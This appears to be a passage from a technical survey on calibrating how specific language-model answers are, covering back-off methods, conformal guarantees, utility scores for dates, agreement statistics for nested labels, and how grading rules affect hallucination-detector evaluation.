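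An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is its position on the list, and a wrong answer or "IDK" scores 0. With λ = 0.5, answers in the first three positions score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The score of an accurate answer depends only on its position, so moving from the first position to the second lowers the score by the same amount whether the step is from a town to its county or from a county to its country, however much detail is lost.

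Accepting correct answers at any level of detail, instead of only the finest, raised measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points for ordinary answers and nearly 20 points for DRAG. Those 20 points come from marking the same answers more generously, so they don't measure DRAG's advantage over ordinary answering. Comparing the two directly gives a smaller gain. With PaLM 2-M, DRAG reduced the share of answers that were wrong at every level from 50% to about 36%. Prompting the model to decline questions it couldn't answer achieved a similar reduction, but left about 20% of questions unanswered, compared with 7% for DRAG. The remaining figures imply that DRAG also gave fewer correct answers at the finest level, roughly 37% instead of 45%, so it sometimes made a correct answer less specific.

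DRAG's accuracy at any level held up for obscure people and places, while its accuracy at the finest level fell steeply. This suggests that models know something coarse about rare subjects. Yona and colleagues point out that coarse answers are easier to guess, which could also explain the result. A model can guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia, but not in which city.

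### Back-off with a guarantee

DRAG doesn't let users set how often its answers should be right. Conformal prediction does, using a threshold chosen on labelled examples, but it normally returns a set of labels from a fixed list, and no list can contain every possible sentence.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use entailment to connect an answer's specificity to conformal prediction. They count an answer as correct if the full truth entails it. Each answer therefore stands for the set of statements that entail it, and is correct exactly when the truth is in that set. For example, "Kentucky" is a correct answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born, because he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, which entails it. Making an answer vaguer enlarges its set, just as adding labels enlarges an ordinary conformal set, and nobody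 has to write the set out.

Their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers the question and splits its answer into separate claims.
2. It samples five more answers and scores each claim by how many of them repeat it.
3. For each labelled question, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, at that threshold and at all higher ones.
4. It picks a threshold high enough for the target share of labelled questions, and removes all claims below it from new answers.

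On biographies, the program raised the share of answers without a single false claim from less than a third to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, it removed a quarter of the claims to raise that share by about 15 points. Each dataset had only 50 questions, half of which were used to choose the threshold. Accuracy was close to the target on average, but it varied across splits of the data with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each test used only 25 questions.

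Although the theory covers any way of making answers vaguer, this program only deletes claims. If the whole answer is "The bridge opened on 1 May 1926", the program can keep it or remove it, but can't shorten the date to "1926".

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) rewrite the claim instead. They draw 100 answers from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and use a larger model to group the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they add the closest alternatives until the set covers a chosen number of samples. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others. For the birthplace of Pepi Litman, "Kyiv" becomes "a major cultural and historical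 center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

Labelled questions determine how many samples the claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues use a version of the conformal method that doesn't require each claim to entail the next, since a language model's rewrites may not do so. On held-out questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. However, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, they tested error limits from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only 45% accuracy. That is higher than GPT-4o's 38.2%, but GPT-4o gave specific answers.

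### Long texts, one claim at a time

A model writing a biography may be sure of some claims and guessing at others. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) extend their climbing rule for categories to texts with many claims. Their method, Selective Abstraction, has the model split its text into claims and state its confidence in each. For every claim below a confidence threshold, the model writes a sequence of vaguer versions, usually three to six, and rates its confidence in those too. The program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies, and the model combines the results into a new text.

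One of their examples is a mistake Google's chatbot Bard made in its first public demonstration, when it said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the very first pictures of an exoplanet. Without the word "first", the claim is true and still informative.

The method measures a claim's information with the formula from category trees, 1 − ln m / ln M, where m is the number of things that fit the claim and M is the total number of things of that kind. Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" has an information value of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. These values depend on which people Wikidata lists. When an AI agent estimated 500 pairs of counts from web searches, its values were within 0.05 of the Wikidata ones only about half the time.

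Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas, and plotted the share of false claims against the information kept. Making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the area under this curve by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for the questions. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Letting the model rewrite each uncertain claim freely, without the ordered sequence, came much closer to the full method, which was ahead by 7% to 8% on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them, and the ordered sequence adds a little more.

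The information measure also counts false details, so removing an invented award or a wrong birth date lowers a text's score even though the reader loses nothing of value. The scores therefore overstate how much useful detail is lost, especially for weak models. The method is also slow, raising the average time per answer for gpt-oss-120b from 109 to 281 seconds.

### What a detail is worth

These methods need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much a detail is worth and how much harm an error does. Ellinger and Groh put numbers on both for dates. They start from a window of 1,000 years and give a correct answer that leaves w years open the value

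value = ln(1,000 / w) / ln(1,000 × 365)

A correct answer scores 1 if it names the day, 0.73 for the month, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and "I don't know" scores 0.

Suppose a model has a 0.60 probability of being right about the day, 0.95 about the year and 0.99 about the decade. The expected scores are:

- Day: 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20
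- Year: 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.46
- Decade: 0.99 × 0.36 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.35

The year is the better answer. The decade is 4 percentage points more likely to be right, but that doesn't make up for the lost detail.

A different cost for errors can change the choice:

| Cost of an error | Day | Year | Decade | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 | day |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.35 | year |
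| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.35 | year |
| 5 | −1.40 | 0.26 | 0.31 | decade |

Giving the day is best if the penalty for an error is below about 0.25, and giving the decade is best if it is above about 3.9. Yona and colleagues' informativeness score sets this penalty to 0, so a guess never scores lower than giving no answer.

The rule also implies that a vague answer needs a higher probability than a precise one to be worth giving. With an error penalty of 1, naming a day is better than saying "I don't know" if the day's probability is above 0.50. The threshold is 0.65 for a year and 0.74 for a decade. A decade with a probability of 0.70 has an expected score of −0.05, so "I don't know" is better.

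Samples don't always determine which answer the rule favors. If the decade is certain, the year is the better answer only when its probability is above 0.88. In set B, "1926" has support of 0.3 and plausibility of 0.7, so the decade is better throughout that range. In sets A and C, the plausibility of "1926" is 1, but its support is only 0.6 in A and 0.1 in C. Both ranges include 0.88, so the samples don't settle the choice, and the system would have to ask again for a year. Even then, a share of samples is only a proxy for the probability of being right. If the 0.95 for the year in the example were really 0.80, its expected score would fall to 0.23 and the decade would be the better answer.

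The values are also open to dispute. If the user already knows that the person was born in the twentieth century, the answer "the twentieth century" has no value, but it still scores 0.18. Starting from a window of 100 years instead of 1,000 reduces a year's value to 0.44 and a decade's to 0.22. The year is still the best answer in the example when the penalty for an error is 1, but the day is now best whenever the penalty is below about 0.52.

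### Training a model to choose the level

Ellinger and Groh use these scores to test whether a model can learn to choose the level on its own, without extra sampling each time it answers. They collected the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people and drew 20 answers to each question from each of four models. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported, or "I don't know" if no value had that much support. For the bridge, an 80% rule like this would choose the decade for sets A, B and C and the century for D.

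The targets therefore depend on what each model's samples agree on. The smallest model, LFM2.5 1.2B, got 89 targets that name a day, while the largest, Gemma 4 31B, got 1,318. Wherever possible, the targets kept the wording of the model's own answers. A few extra examples came from GRANOLA-EQ, where a level counted as known if the model rated the correct answer above 20 wrong ones under three phrasings of the question.

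The table shows the results for dates of people who were not in the training data. For the fixed level, Ellinger and Groh took a model's original answers and cut any date more precise than a given level, such as the year, back to that level. They left coarser answers unchanged. They chose the level afterwards to give the best score on the same test.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | DRAG score | Score at best fixed level |
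|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.84% | 55.97% | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.36% | 69.50% | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.01% | 70.13% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.00% | 62.58% | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Accuracy rose by between 9.12 and 42.13 percentage points. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of improvement, because coarser answers are easier to get right, and the fixed level had the highest accuracy for every model. The score is a better test because it penalizes lost detail. On the score, training clearly beat the fixed level for Ministral, but its leads for LFM and Qwen were within the margin of error. For Gemma, cutting every date to its year was clearly better than training.

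A control experiment supports the explanation that agreement among samples matters. Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on its own ordinary answers, rewritten in the same style but at their original level of detail. Accuracy on dates fell slightly, to 12.89%, whereas training on the same questions with the values that samples agreed on raised it to 58.18%.

Results for places were more mixed. LFM and Qwen gained on both measures. Ministral's accuracy fell by 12 points, but its score rose because it made fewer errors. Gemma hardly changed. If errors carry no penalty, training lowers the score for places for all four models and the score for dates for Qwen. In these cases, the benefit of training comes from avoiding errors, so a user who doesn't mind errors gains nothing from it.

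The 80% rule may partly explain Gemma's poor result. On a separate set of people, requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the average score of Gemma's date targets from 0.26 to 0.36 and lowered the share of questions with a usable target only from 91% to 86%. The utility rule also supports a stricter threshold, because a year that is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.23, which makes a nearly certain decade the better answer.

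Outside dates and places, it can be hard to say which of two answers is more specific. Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from the original and trained models and agreed on 68% of them (kappa 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some disagreement is unavoidable, because answers such as "a Scottish novelist" and "a thriller writer" overlap but neither entails the other, so they have no fixed order. After discussing their differences, the annotators judged the trained model's answer less specific in 65 pairs, equally specific in 80 and more specific in 17. The other 38 pairs involved a refusal to answer or couldn't be ordered.

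### True answers that say almost nothing

A system can make nearly all its answers true by making them vague enough. Selective Abstraction gives the example of a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b. Originally, 70% of its claims were false. At a threshold of 75, this fell to 38%, and the text still named several of his films. At 98, it fell to 17%, but the remaining claims included the statement that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

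A vague rewrite can also fail to be a coarser version of the original answer. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to match a requested level of confidence. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim that gives only the year, which is sensible. For higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not "a typical or common birthdate". The original date doesn't entail this claim, and the claim tells the reader nothing useful.

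Removing some details can make the remaining ones misleading. In another example from Goren and colleagues, a text about the Ice Bucket Challenge originally says that the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the larger sum disappears, and the text says only that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s, which a reader would take as the total. Such cases may be rare. In ten biographies with 114 links between claims, only four links left a claim unclear after its context had become vaguer or disappeared. But that check covered only claims that were hard to interpret, so it could miss claims that are clear but misleading, like the one about $2.8 million.

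Some evaluations reward answers that contain almost no information. Ellinger and Groh also compared answers using a rule that ranks a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error, and favors the more specific answer only when both are correct. Under this rule, stock sentences such as "*Henriade* was written by an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that back-off could make weak systems look trustworthy just because their answers are vague. It recommends reporting both how much detail the answers keep and how often the evidence supports them. The score for dates partly guards against this problem, since it gives almost no credit to an answer that leaves most of the 1,000 years open.

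### When the user wants the best guess

Someone searching a newspaper archive may prefer an exact date that is 60% likely to be right over a year that is 95% likely to be right, because a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes. In the utility rule, this user has a low penalty for a wrong answer, so the exact date is the right choice. A system that always backs off to a less specific answer makes that choice for the user without taking the penalty into account.

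Some evidence suggests that back-off can remove more detail than readers would like. Goren and colleagues had judges compare 100 pairs of original and vaguer texts without knowing which was which. By majority vote, judges found the vaguer text more useful in 58 pairs and the original more useful in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, they favored the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the vaguer text in only 3. GPT-5.2 also had the fewest false claims to remove, so its readers lost more correct detail for each error avoided. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a threshold suited to a weak model can be too strict for a strong one.

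A system can give both answers, as in "1926, most likely 1 May", and state a probability for the day. Ellinger and Groh note that a bare "probably" before a full date leaves unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Giving the year first and then the day as a guess removes that ambiguity. For Mark Bils, the samples gave a different day each time, so there is no best guess worth adding.

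### When every sample is wrong

Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey in all 20 samples, but he was born on 29 April 1893. The original model answered "January 29, 1898" and the trained one answered "1898", so training removed the day and month but kept the wrong year. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but the samples all agreed on 1898 and so gave no reason to choose a less specific answer. Gemma also said in all 20 samples that Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, although he died in Mombasa.

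Choosing the threshold on labelled questions shows how common such errors are, but not which answers contain them. If 10% of a model's unanimous answers are false, no threshold on agreement can bring the error rate down to 5% unless the system withholds even unanimous answers or makes them less specific, though most of them are right. To distinguish the model's wrong birth year for Urey from its correct unanimous answers, the system needs evidence from outside the samples, such as a reference work.

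## Agreement statistics for nested and overlapping labels

Evidence from outside the samples often comes from raters, the people or models who supply reference answers and mark a system's answers right or wrong. Raters also choose different levels of detail. If one dates a photograph to 1926 and another to the 1920s, as may happen, the most common agreement statistics count that as a complete disagreement.

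Suppose two raters each date the same 100 photographs of bridges. The table counts the photographs for each pair of labels:

| | Rater 2: "1926" | Rater 2: "the 1920s" | Rater 2: "1931" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: "1926" | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Rater 1: "the 1920s" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 1: "1931" | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The raters give the same label to 70 photographs, nested labels to another 20, and mutually exclusive labels to the remaining 10.

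### Kappa and agreement by chance

Raw agreement of 70% is hard to compare with other results, because raters who guessed would also agree sometimes. How often depends on the labels, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two raters who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, but with three labels they agree only a third of the time. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for both effects:

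κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned the labels without looking at the photographs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Rater 1 labels 70% of the photographs "1926", 10% "the 1920s" and 20% "1931". Rater 2 uses the same labels for 40%, 30% and 30%. The observed agreement is 0.70 and the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.37, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.524.

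Converting every label to its decade raises raw agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.737. Raw agreement can't fall when labels become coarser, but kappa can. Suppose two other raters agree on 45 photographs from 1926 and 45 from 1929. On the last ten, one rater says 1926 and the other says 1931, with each rater giving the earlier year five times. Their kappa is 0.817 for years and −0.053 for decades, although they agree on the same 90 photographs at both levels. Each rater places 95% of the photographs in the 1920s, so they would agree on the decade 90.5% of the time by chance. Anyone who compares kappas across levels of detail should therefore report raw agreement too.

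### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Weighted kappa allows some disagreements to count less than others. It needs a distance for every pair of labels, which is normally 0 for identical labels and 1 for the worst disagreement:

weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between the two raters' labels, and Dₑ is the average distance expected by chance. If every pair of different labels has distance 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa. If nested labels have distance 0.5 instead, Dₒ is (20 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.20 and Dₑ is 0.505, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.505 = 0.604.

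Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, but it pools the labels before calculating the disagreement expected by chance. Its Dₑ is the average distance over all pairs of the 200 labels, regardless of rater or photograph. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels. If the labels are numbers and the distance is the squared difference, alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. For the photographs, alpha is 0.498 if only exact matches count as agreement and 0.590 if nested labels have a distance of 0.5.

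Geertzen and Bunt applied weighted kappa to a tree of labels, in a study that Artstein and Poesio describe. Two annotators labelled the function of each utterance in a dialogue, and an annotator who was unsure could choose a broader label, such as "yes-no question" instead of "check". Two different labels had a distance below 1 only if one was an ancestor of the other, and the distance grew with the number of levels between them. This gave higher values than ordinary kappa, but Artstein and Poesio doubt that the higher values necessarily describe the annotators' agreement any better. They add that a tree may not match the mistakes people make, since a yes-no question may be easier to confuse with a statement than with a question that starts with "what" or "why".

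### MASI and the choice of encoding

Passonneau (2006) proposed a distance for labels that are sets, in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. One use is marking all the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. Annotators usually miss a few phrases, so their sets rarely match exactly even when they understand the text in the same way. The distance is

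MASI distance = 1 − J × M

J is the number of members the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either set. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap without containment and 0 if they share nothing.

To use MASI on dates, we have to turn each date into a set, which we can reasonably do in at least two ways. We can list the possible years, so that "1926" is a set of one year and "the 1920s" is a set of ten. J is then 0.1 and the distance is 1 − 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.93. Or we can list the labels on the path down the tree, so that "the 1920s" contains only the decade and "1926" contains the decade and the year. J is then 0.5 and the distance is 1 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.67.

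When labels are sets of years, a nested pair therefore counts as almost a complete disagreement. The result for paths depends on how many levels they include. Adding "the twentieth century" to every path lowers the distance for the nested pair from 0.67 to 0.56. It also lowers the distance between "1926" and "1931" from 1 to 0.93, because both paths now include the century. The nested pair has exactly the same distance when the labels are sets of years, so a MASI distance of 0.93 can result from either a difference in detail or a contradiction.

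MASI can also assign a smaller distance to overlapping labels than to nested ones. As sets of years, "between 1924 and 1927" and "between 1926 and 1929" share two of six years, which gives a distance of 0.89. The distance between "1926" and "the 1920s" is larger, even though the first entails the second.

The name "MASI" doesn't fully identify the formula, either. Artstein and Poesio multiply two distances instead of two similarities. For nested labels, their version is 1/3 × (1 − J), which gives 0.30 for sets of years and 0.17 for paths. Passonneau earlier used a simpler distance that ignores the sizes of the sets: 1/3 for containment, 2/3 for other overlaps and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The table shows alpha for the same 100 photographs under each choice. Paths here start at the decade, so labels that exclude each other always have a distance of 1.

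| Treatment of nested labels | Distance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Complete disagreement | 1 | 0.498 |
| MASI, sets of years | 0.93 | 0.509 |
| MASI, paths | 0.67 | 0.555 |
| Containment only | 0.33 | 0.630 |
| Artstein and Poesio's formula, sets of years | 0.30 | 0.639 |
| Artstein and Poesio's formula, paths | 0.17 | 0.678 |
| Complete agreement | 0 | 0.735 |

Researchers often treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value, so an evaluator who tried several distances could report these labels as either reliable or unreliable. Artstein and Poesio saw a large effect of this kind in their own experiment, in which 18 people linked pronouns and other phrases to earlier mentions of the same thing. Alpha was similar to an unweighted coefficient when the label was the earlier mention a person picked, but drastically different when the label was the whole chain of mentions.

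For dates, the containment-only distance on sets of years is probably the best default. It always places nested labels closer than overlapping ones, and overlapping labels closer than exclusive ones. It also gives the same result whether the finest unit is a year or a day. Its drawback is that "the twentieth century" is as close to "1926" as "the 1920s" is, so it suits labels that span only a few levels.

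### Spreading a coarse label over its years

Another approach removes the nesting before measuring agreement. Melamed and Resnik (2000), in *Tagger Evaluation Given Hierarchical Tag Sets*, treat a coarse label as an incomplete choice among the finest labels below it. They divide its weight evenly among those labels, so "the 1920s" becomes a weight of 0.1 on each of ten years, while "1926" has a weight of 1 on that year. The agreement on an item is the sum, over all years, of one rater's weight times the other's. They use the average over items as the observed agreement in kappa and calculate chance agreement from the pooled weights.

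Identical coarse labels score no higher than nested ones. For example, "the 1920s" and "1926" have an agreement of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Two raters who both say "the 1920s" also have an agreement of 0.1, since each of the ten years contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

For the 100 photographs, the raters gain 2 points of raw agreement from the 20 nested pairs but lose 9 points from the 10 photographs that they both date to the 1920s. Although the method is meant to give partial credit for nesting, it lowers kappa to 0.392, from 0.496 for the original labels with the same pooling. Kappa can be low even when raters never differ. If both date the same 50 photographs to the 1920s and the other 50 to 1931, their kappa is 0.379.

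The low values make sense as estimates of how often the raters would agree if each had to name a year and picked one at random from the years their label allows. On this reading, a coarse label reflects missing knowledge, and the method counts non-specificity as disagreement. If a rater wrote "the 1920s" only because the instructions seemed to call for a decade, the method records a disagreement that doesn't exist. Melamed and Resnik acknowledge that the even division will be false in most individual cases, but expect most of the errors to cancel when researchers compare systems over many words. That argument doesn't help with two raters who both say "the 1920s", because dividing the label evenly among years always lowers their agreement.

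Their method for scoring a system against a reference label avoids this problem. The score is the total weight that the system's answer puts on the years the reference allows. If both say "the 1920s", the score is 1. If the reference is "the 1920s" and the system says "1926", the score is also 1, but if the reference is "1926" and the system says "the 1920s", it is 0.1. This suits a task where one label is the standard, though it gives a system full credit for a specific year when the reference supports only the decade. The kappa version treats the two raters as equals, so swapping them doesn't change the score.

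### One yes-or-no decision per label

*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) treats every possible label as a box that a rater either ticks or leaves empty. Observed agreement is the share of boxes on which two raters match, including boxes that both leave empty.

MASI is not corrected for chance unless it is used inside a coefficient such as alpha. In one set of simulations, raters who ticked boxes independently of one another had an average MASI similarity of 0.35 when they ticked 20% of the boxes, 0.55 at 50% and 0.79 at 80%. Raters can therefore have a high MASI similarity without sharing any understanding of the items.

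They view alpha more favourably, describing it as the more general framework, and do not present their own coefficient as a replacement. When chance agreement is based on pooled labels, their coefficient equals alpha with the share of mismatched boxes as the distance, apart from a small correction for sample size.

The paper's main warning is about the choice of chance correction. In a small example, three people marked four sentences from news articles for 31 types of bias. Agreement was 0.232 with a correction based on pooled labels, 0.828 with chance agreement fixed at 0.5, and 0.903 with a third correction, AC1. Removing the 20 types that nobody had used left the first value unchanged but lowered the others to 0.515 and 0.646. A list of every year in a century would also contain many years that nobody selects, so the last two corrections could make raters look reliable just because the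 list is long.

Menzner and Leidner limit their analysis to labels without a hierarchy, and for hierarchical labels they recommend alpha with a distance designed for the subject, or a statistical model of the raters. Dates show one reason for the limit. If raters tick only the label they mean, the nested labels "1926" and "the 1920s" differ on two boxes, as do the contradictory labels "1926" and "1931". If raters also tick every broader label, the nested pair differs on one box and the contradictory pair on four, which matches their distances in the tree. Box-by-box agreement can therefore give sensible results for a tree only if the instructions require raters to tick the broader labels as well.

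### Forcing a choice between defensible labels

All these statistics start from the labels that raters recorded, which may leave out other labels they would have accepted. Suppose two raters both know that a bridge opened in 1926. "1926" and "the 1920s" are both correct, so on a form that allows only one label, one rater may choose the year and the other the decade. On a form where raters must tick every correct label, these two would tick both, and a rater who knows only the decade would tick only the decade. The second form therefore separates missing knowledge from a preference for one level of detail.

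*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for model judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. To choose a judge, developers usually ask several people to pick one rating for each item, treat the majority rating as correct, and prefer the model that matches it most often. The paper compares this "forced choice" with "response sets", in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable.

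An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains how forced choice can favour the wrong judge. Suppose people and a model agree that a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. If the people tend to answer "not toxic" when forced to choose and the model tends to answer "toxic", the model appears to be wrong. Forced choices alone can't reveal that they agree, because different response sets can lead to the same choices. The paper proves that the response sets can be recovered only if the form has a separate option for each possible set, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

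The earlier version tested five models as judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The collection has no response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated them, varying the probability that a person who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the chosen judge made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment.

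| Probability of also accepting "toxic" | Judge chosen by match with the majority | Judge chosen by response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The paper's headline figure is that, at a probability of 0.3, the usual method picks a judge that does 34% worse than the best one. But when people have little or no doubt beyond what their choices show, the usual method picks the best judge and the response-set method picks a very poor one. The response-set method here chooses the judge with the smallest average squared error in the share of raters who would accept each rating. A judge can have a small average error and still put a comment on the wrong side of the threshold for blocking it.

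The final version tests nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks and finds that judges chosen using response sets perform up to 31% better. This is stronger evidence than one dataset with simulated sets, but 31% is the best case. An evaluator should check the chosen judge on the decision it will make, such as blocking comments, instead of relying on any agreement statistic alone.

The number of raters also matters. In simulations for the earlier version, decisions based on one rater differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per item on a form with an option for every response set worked as well as three on an ordinary form.

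### A procedure for nested labels

For labels that may be nested, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. State which labels can be true together and which levels of detail raters may use. Then either ask for the most specific label each rater is sure of, or ask for every label that is right.
2. Choose the encoding, the distance and the chance correction before seeing any labels. Publish the distance for a few example pairs, since the name of a statistic doesn't determine it.
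3. Report strict agreement, which counts only identical labels, next to lenient agreement, which also counts nested ones.
4. Count the nested, overlapping and exclusive pairs separately.

For the 100 photographs, strict agreement is 70% with a kappa of 0.524, and lenient agreement is 90% with a kappa of 0.737. The lenient kappa needs its own chance correction because raters meet a looser standard by chance more often. Here, the agreement expected by chance rises from 37% to 62%.

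Essential AI (2025) makes such a correction in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, a collection of web pages that language models have labelled by subject and type. Each model can give a page one or two labels of each kind, and two models agree if they share at least one. The correction accounts for how many labels each model gives and which ones it uses. Reporting each level separately also shows that agreement was lower on finer subjects. DeepSeek-V3's average kappa with two reference models was 0.92 on broad subjects such as science, 0.86 on finer ones such as mathematics and 0.71 on the finest, such as algebra.

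The fourth step matters because one overall number can hide the sources of disagreement, as Artstein warns in a later handbook chapter. For example, in *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), people matched phrases in car adverts with entries in the manufacturer's list of features, and a phrase could match several entries. Two people chose exactly the same entries in 52.5% of 118 comparisons, and alpha with MASI was 0.556. In another 30 comparisons, their choices overlapped and one person had chosen more entries. The remaining 26 had no entry in common, so MASI gives them all the maximum distance. In 23 of these, the cause was again that one person had left out entries the other had chosen, and in the other three the two people had made competing choices.

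Ventirozos and colleagues used the same statistics to decide whether Gemini 3.6 Flash could label adverts without a person. Its alpha with human annotators was 0.679, higher than the 0.556 between human annotators. The comparisons between humans covered 108 tasks and those with the model covered 1,301, so the researchers conclude only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

An evaluator can also use the breakdown to decide what to fix. A large number of nested pairs suggests that the instructions about detail are unclear. The facts behind exclusive pairs need checking, and such pairs may be a reason to send an item for review.

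Lenient agreement can be high even when one rater's labels are vague. If Rater 1 dates half the photographs to 1926 and half to 1931, and Rater 2 writes "the twentieth century" every time, the two raters' labels never conflict. Lenient alpha is then 1, although Rater 2 has not distinguished any photograph from another. Lenient kappa is undefined, because the expected disagreement is also 0. An evaluator should therefore report how often each rater uses each level of detail. In the original example, Rater 1 names a year for 90 of the 100 photographs and Rater 2 for 70.

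## Testing a score as a hallucination detector

To test whether an uncertainty score detects wrong answers, an evaluator has to label each answer right or wrong, and those labels also depend on the level of detail required. If a bridge opened in 1926, "the 1920s" is right if a decade is enough but wrong if the evaluator requires the year. Changing this requirement alone can make the same score look perfect or worse than random.

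### One score, two AUROCs

Suppose a system shows the user one answer from each of the four bridge sets. The bridge opened in 1926 in the first three cases and in 1931 in the last.

| Set | Answer shown | True year | Support for the answer shown | Support for the best-supported year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "1926" | 1926 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | "the 1920s" | 1926 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | "the 1920s" | 1926 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
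| D | "1926" | 1931 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The confidence score here is the support for the answer shown. If coarse answers count as right, the only wrong answer is the one for D. It has the lowest support of the four, so all three right answers score higher and the AUROC is 1.0. If the grader requires a year, the only right answer is the one for A. Its support of 0.6 is higher than D's but lower than B's and C's, so it outscores only one of the three wrong answers and the AUROC is 0.33.

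Scoring each case by its best-supported year swaps the two values. The AUROC is 0.33 if coarse answers count as right and 1.0 if the grader requires a year. An evaluator could also drop coarse answers from the test, which leaves only A and D.

| Score | Coarse answers right | Coarse answers wrong | Coarse answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the answer shown | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Support for the best-supported year | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
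| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Support for the answer shown measures confidence in that answer at its own level of detail, while support for the best year measures whether the model can name a year. Each score works when the grading rule uses the same level of detail as the score. Semantic entropy isn't tied to either level and makes one mistake under each rule. It is too high for B if the rule accepts decades and too low for C if the rule rejects them.

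Four cases are far too few to compare scores, and the grading rule has less effect when a system seldom gives coarse answers. It matters most for the systems that handle uncertainty most carefully, because they often back off to coarser answers.

### How current graders treat a true but coarser answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. A language model grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference without contradicting it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, and "not attempted" if it neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it.

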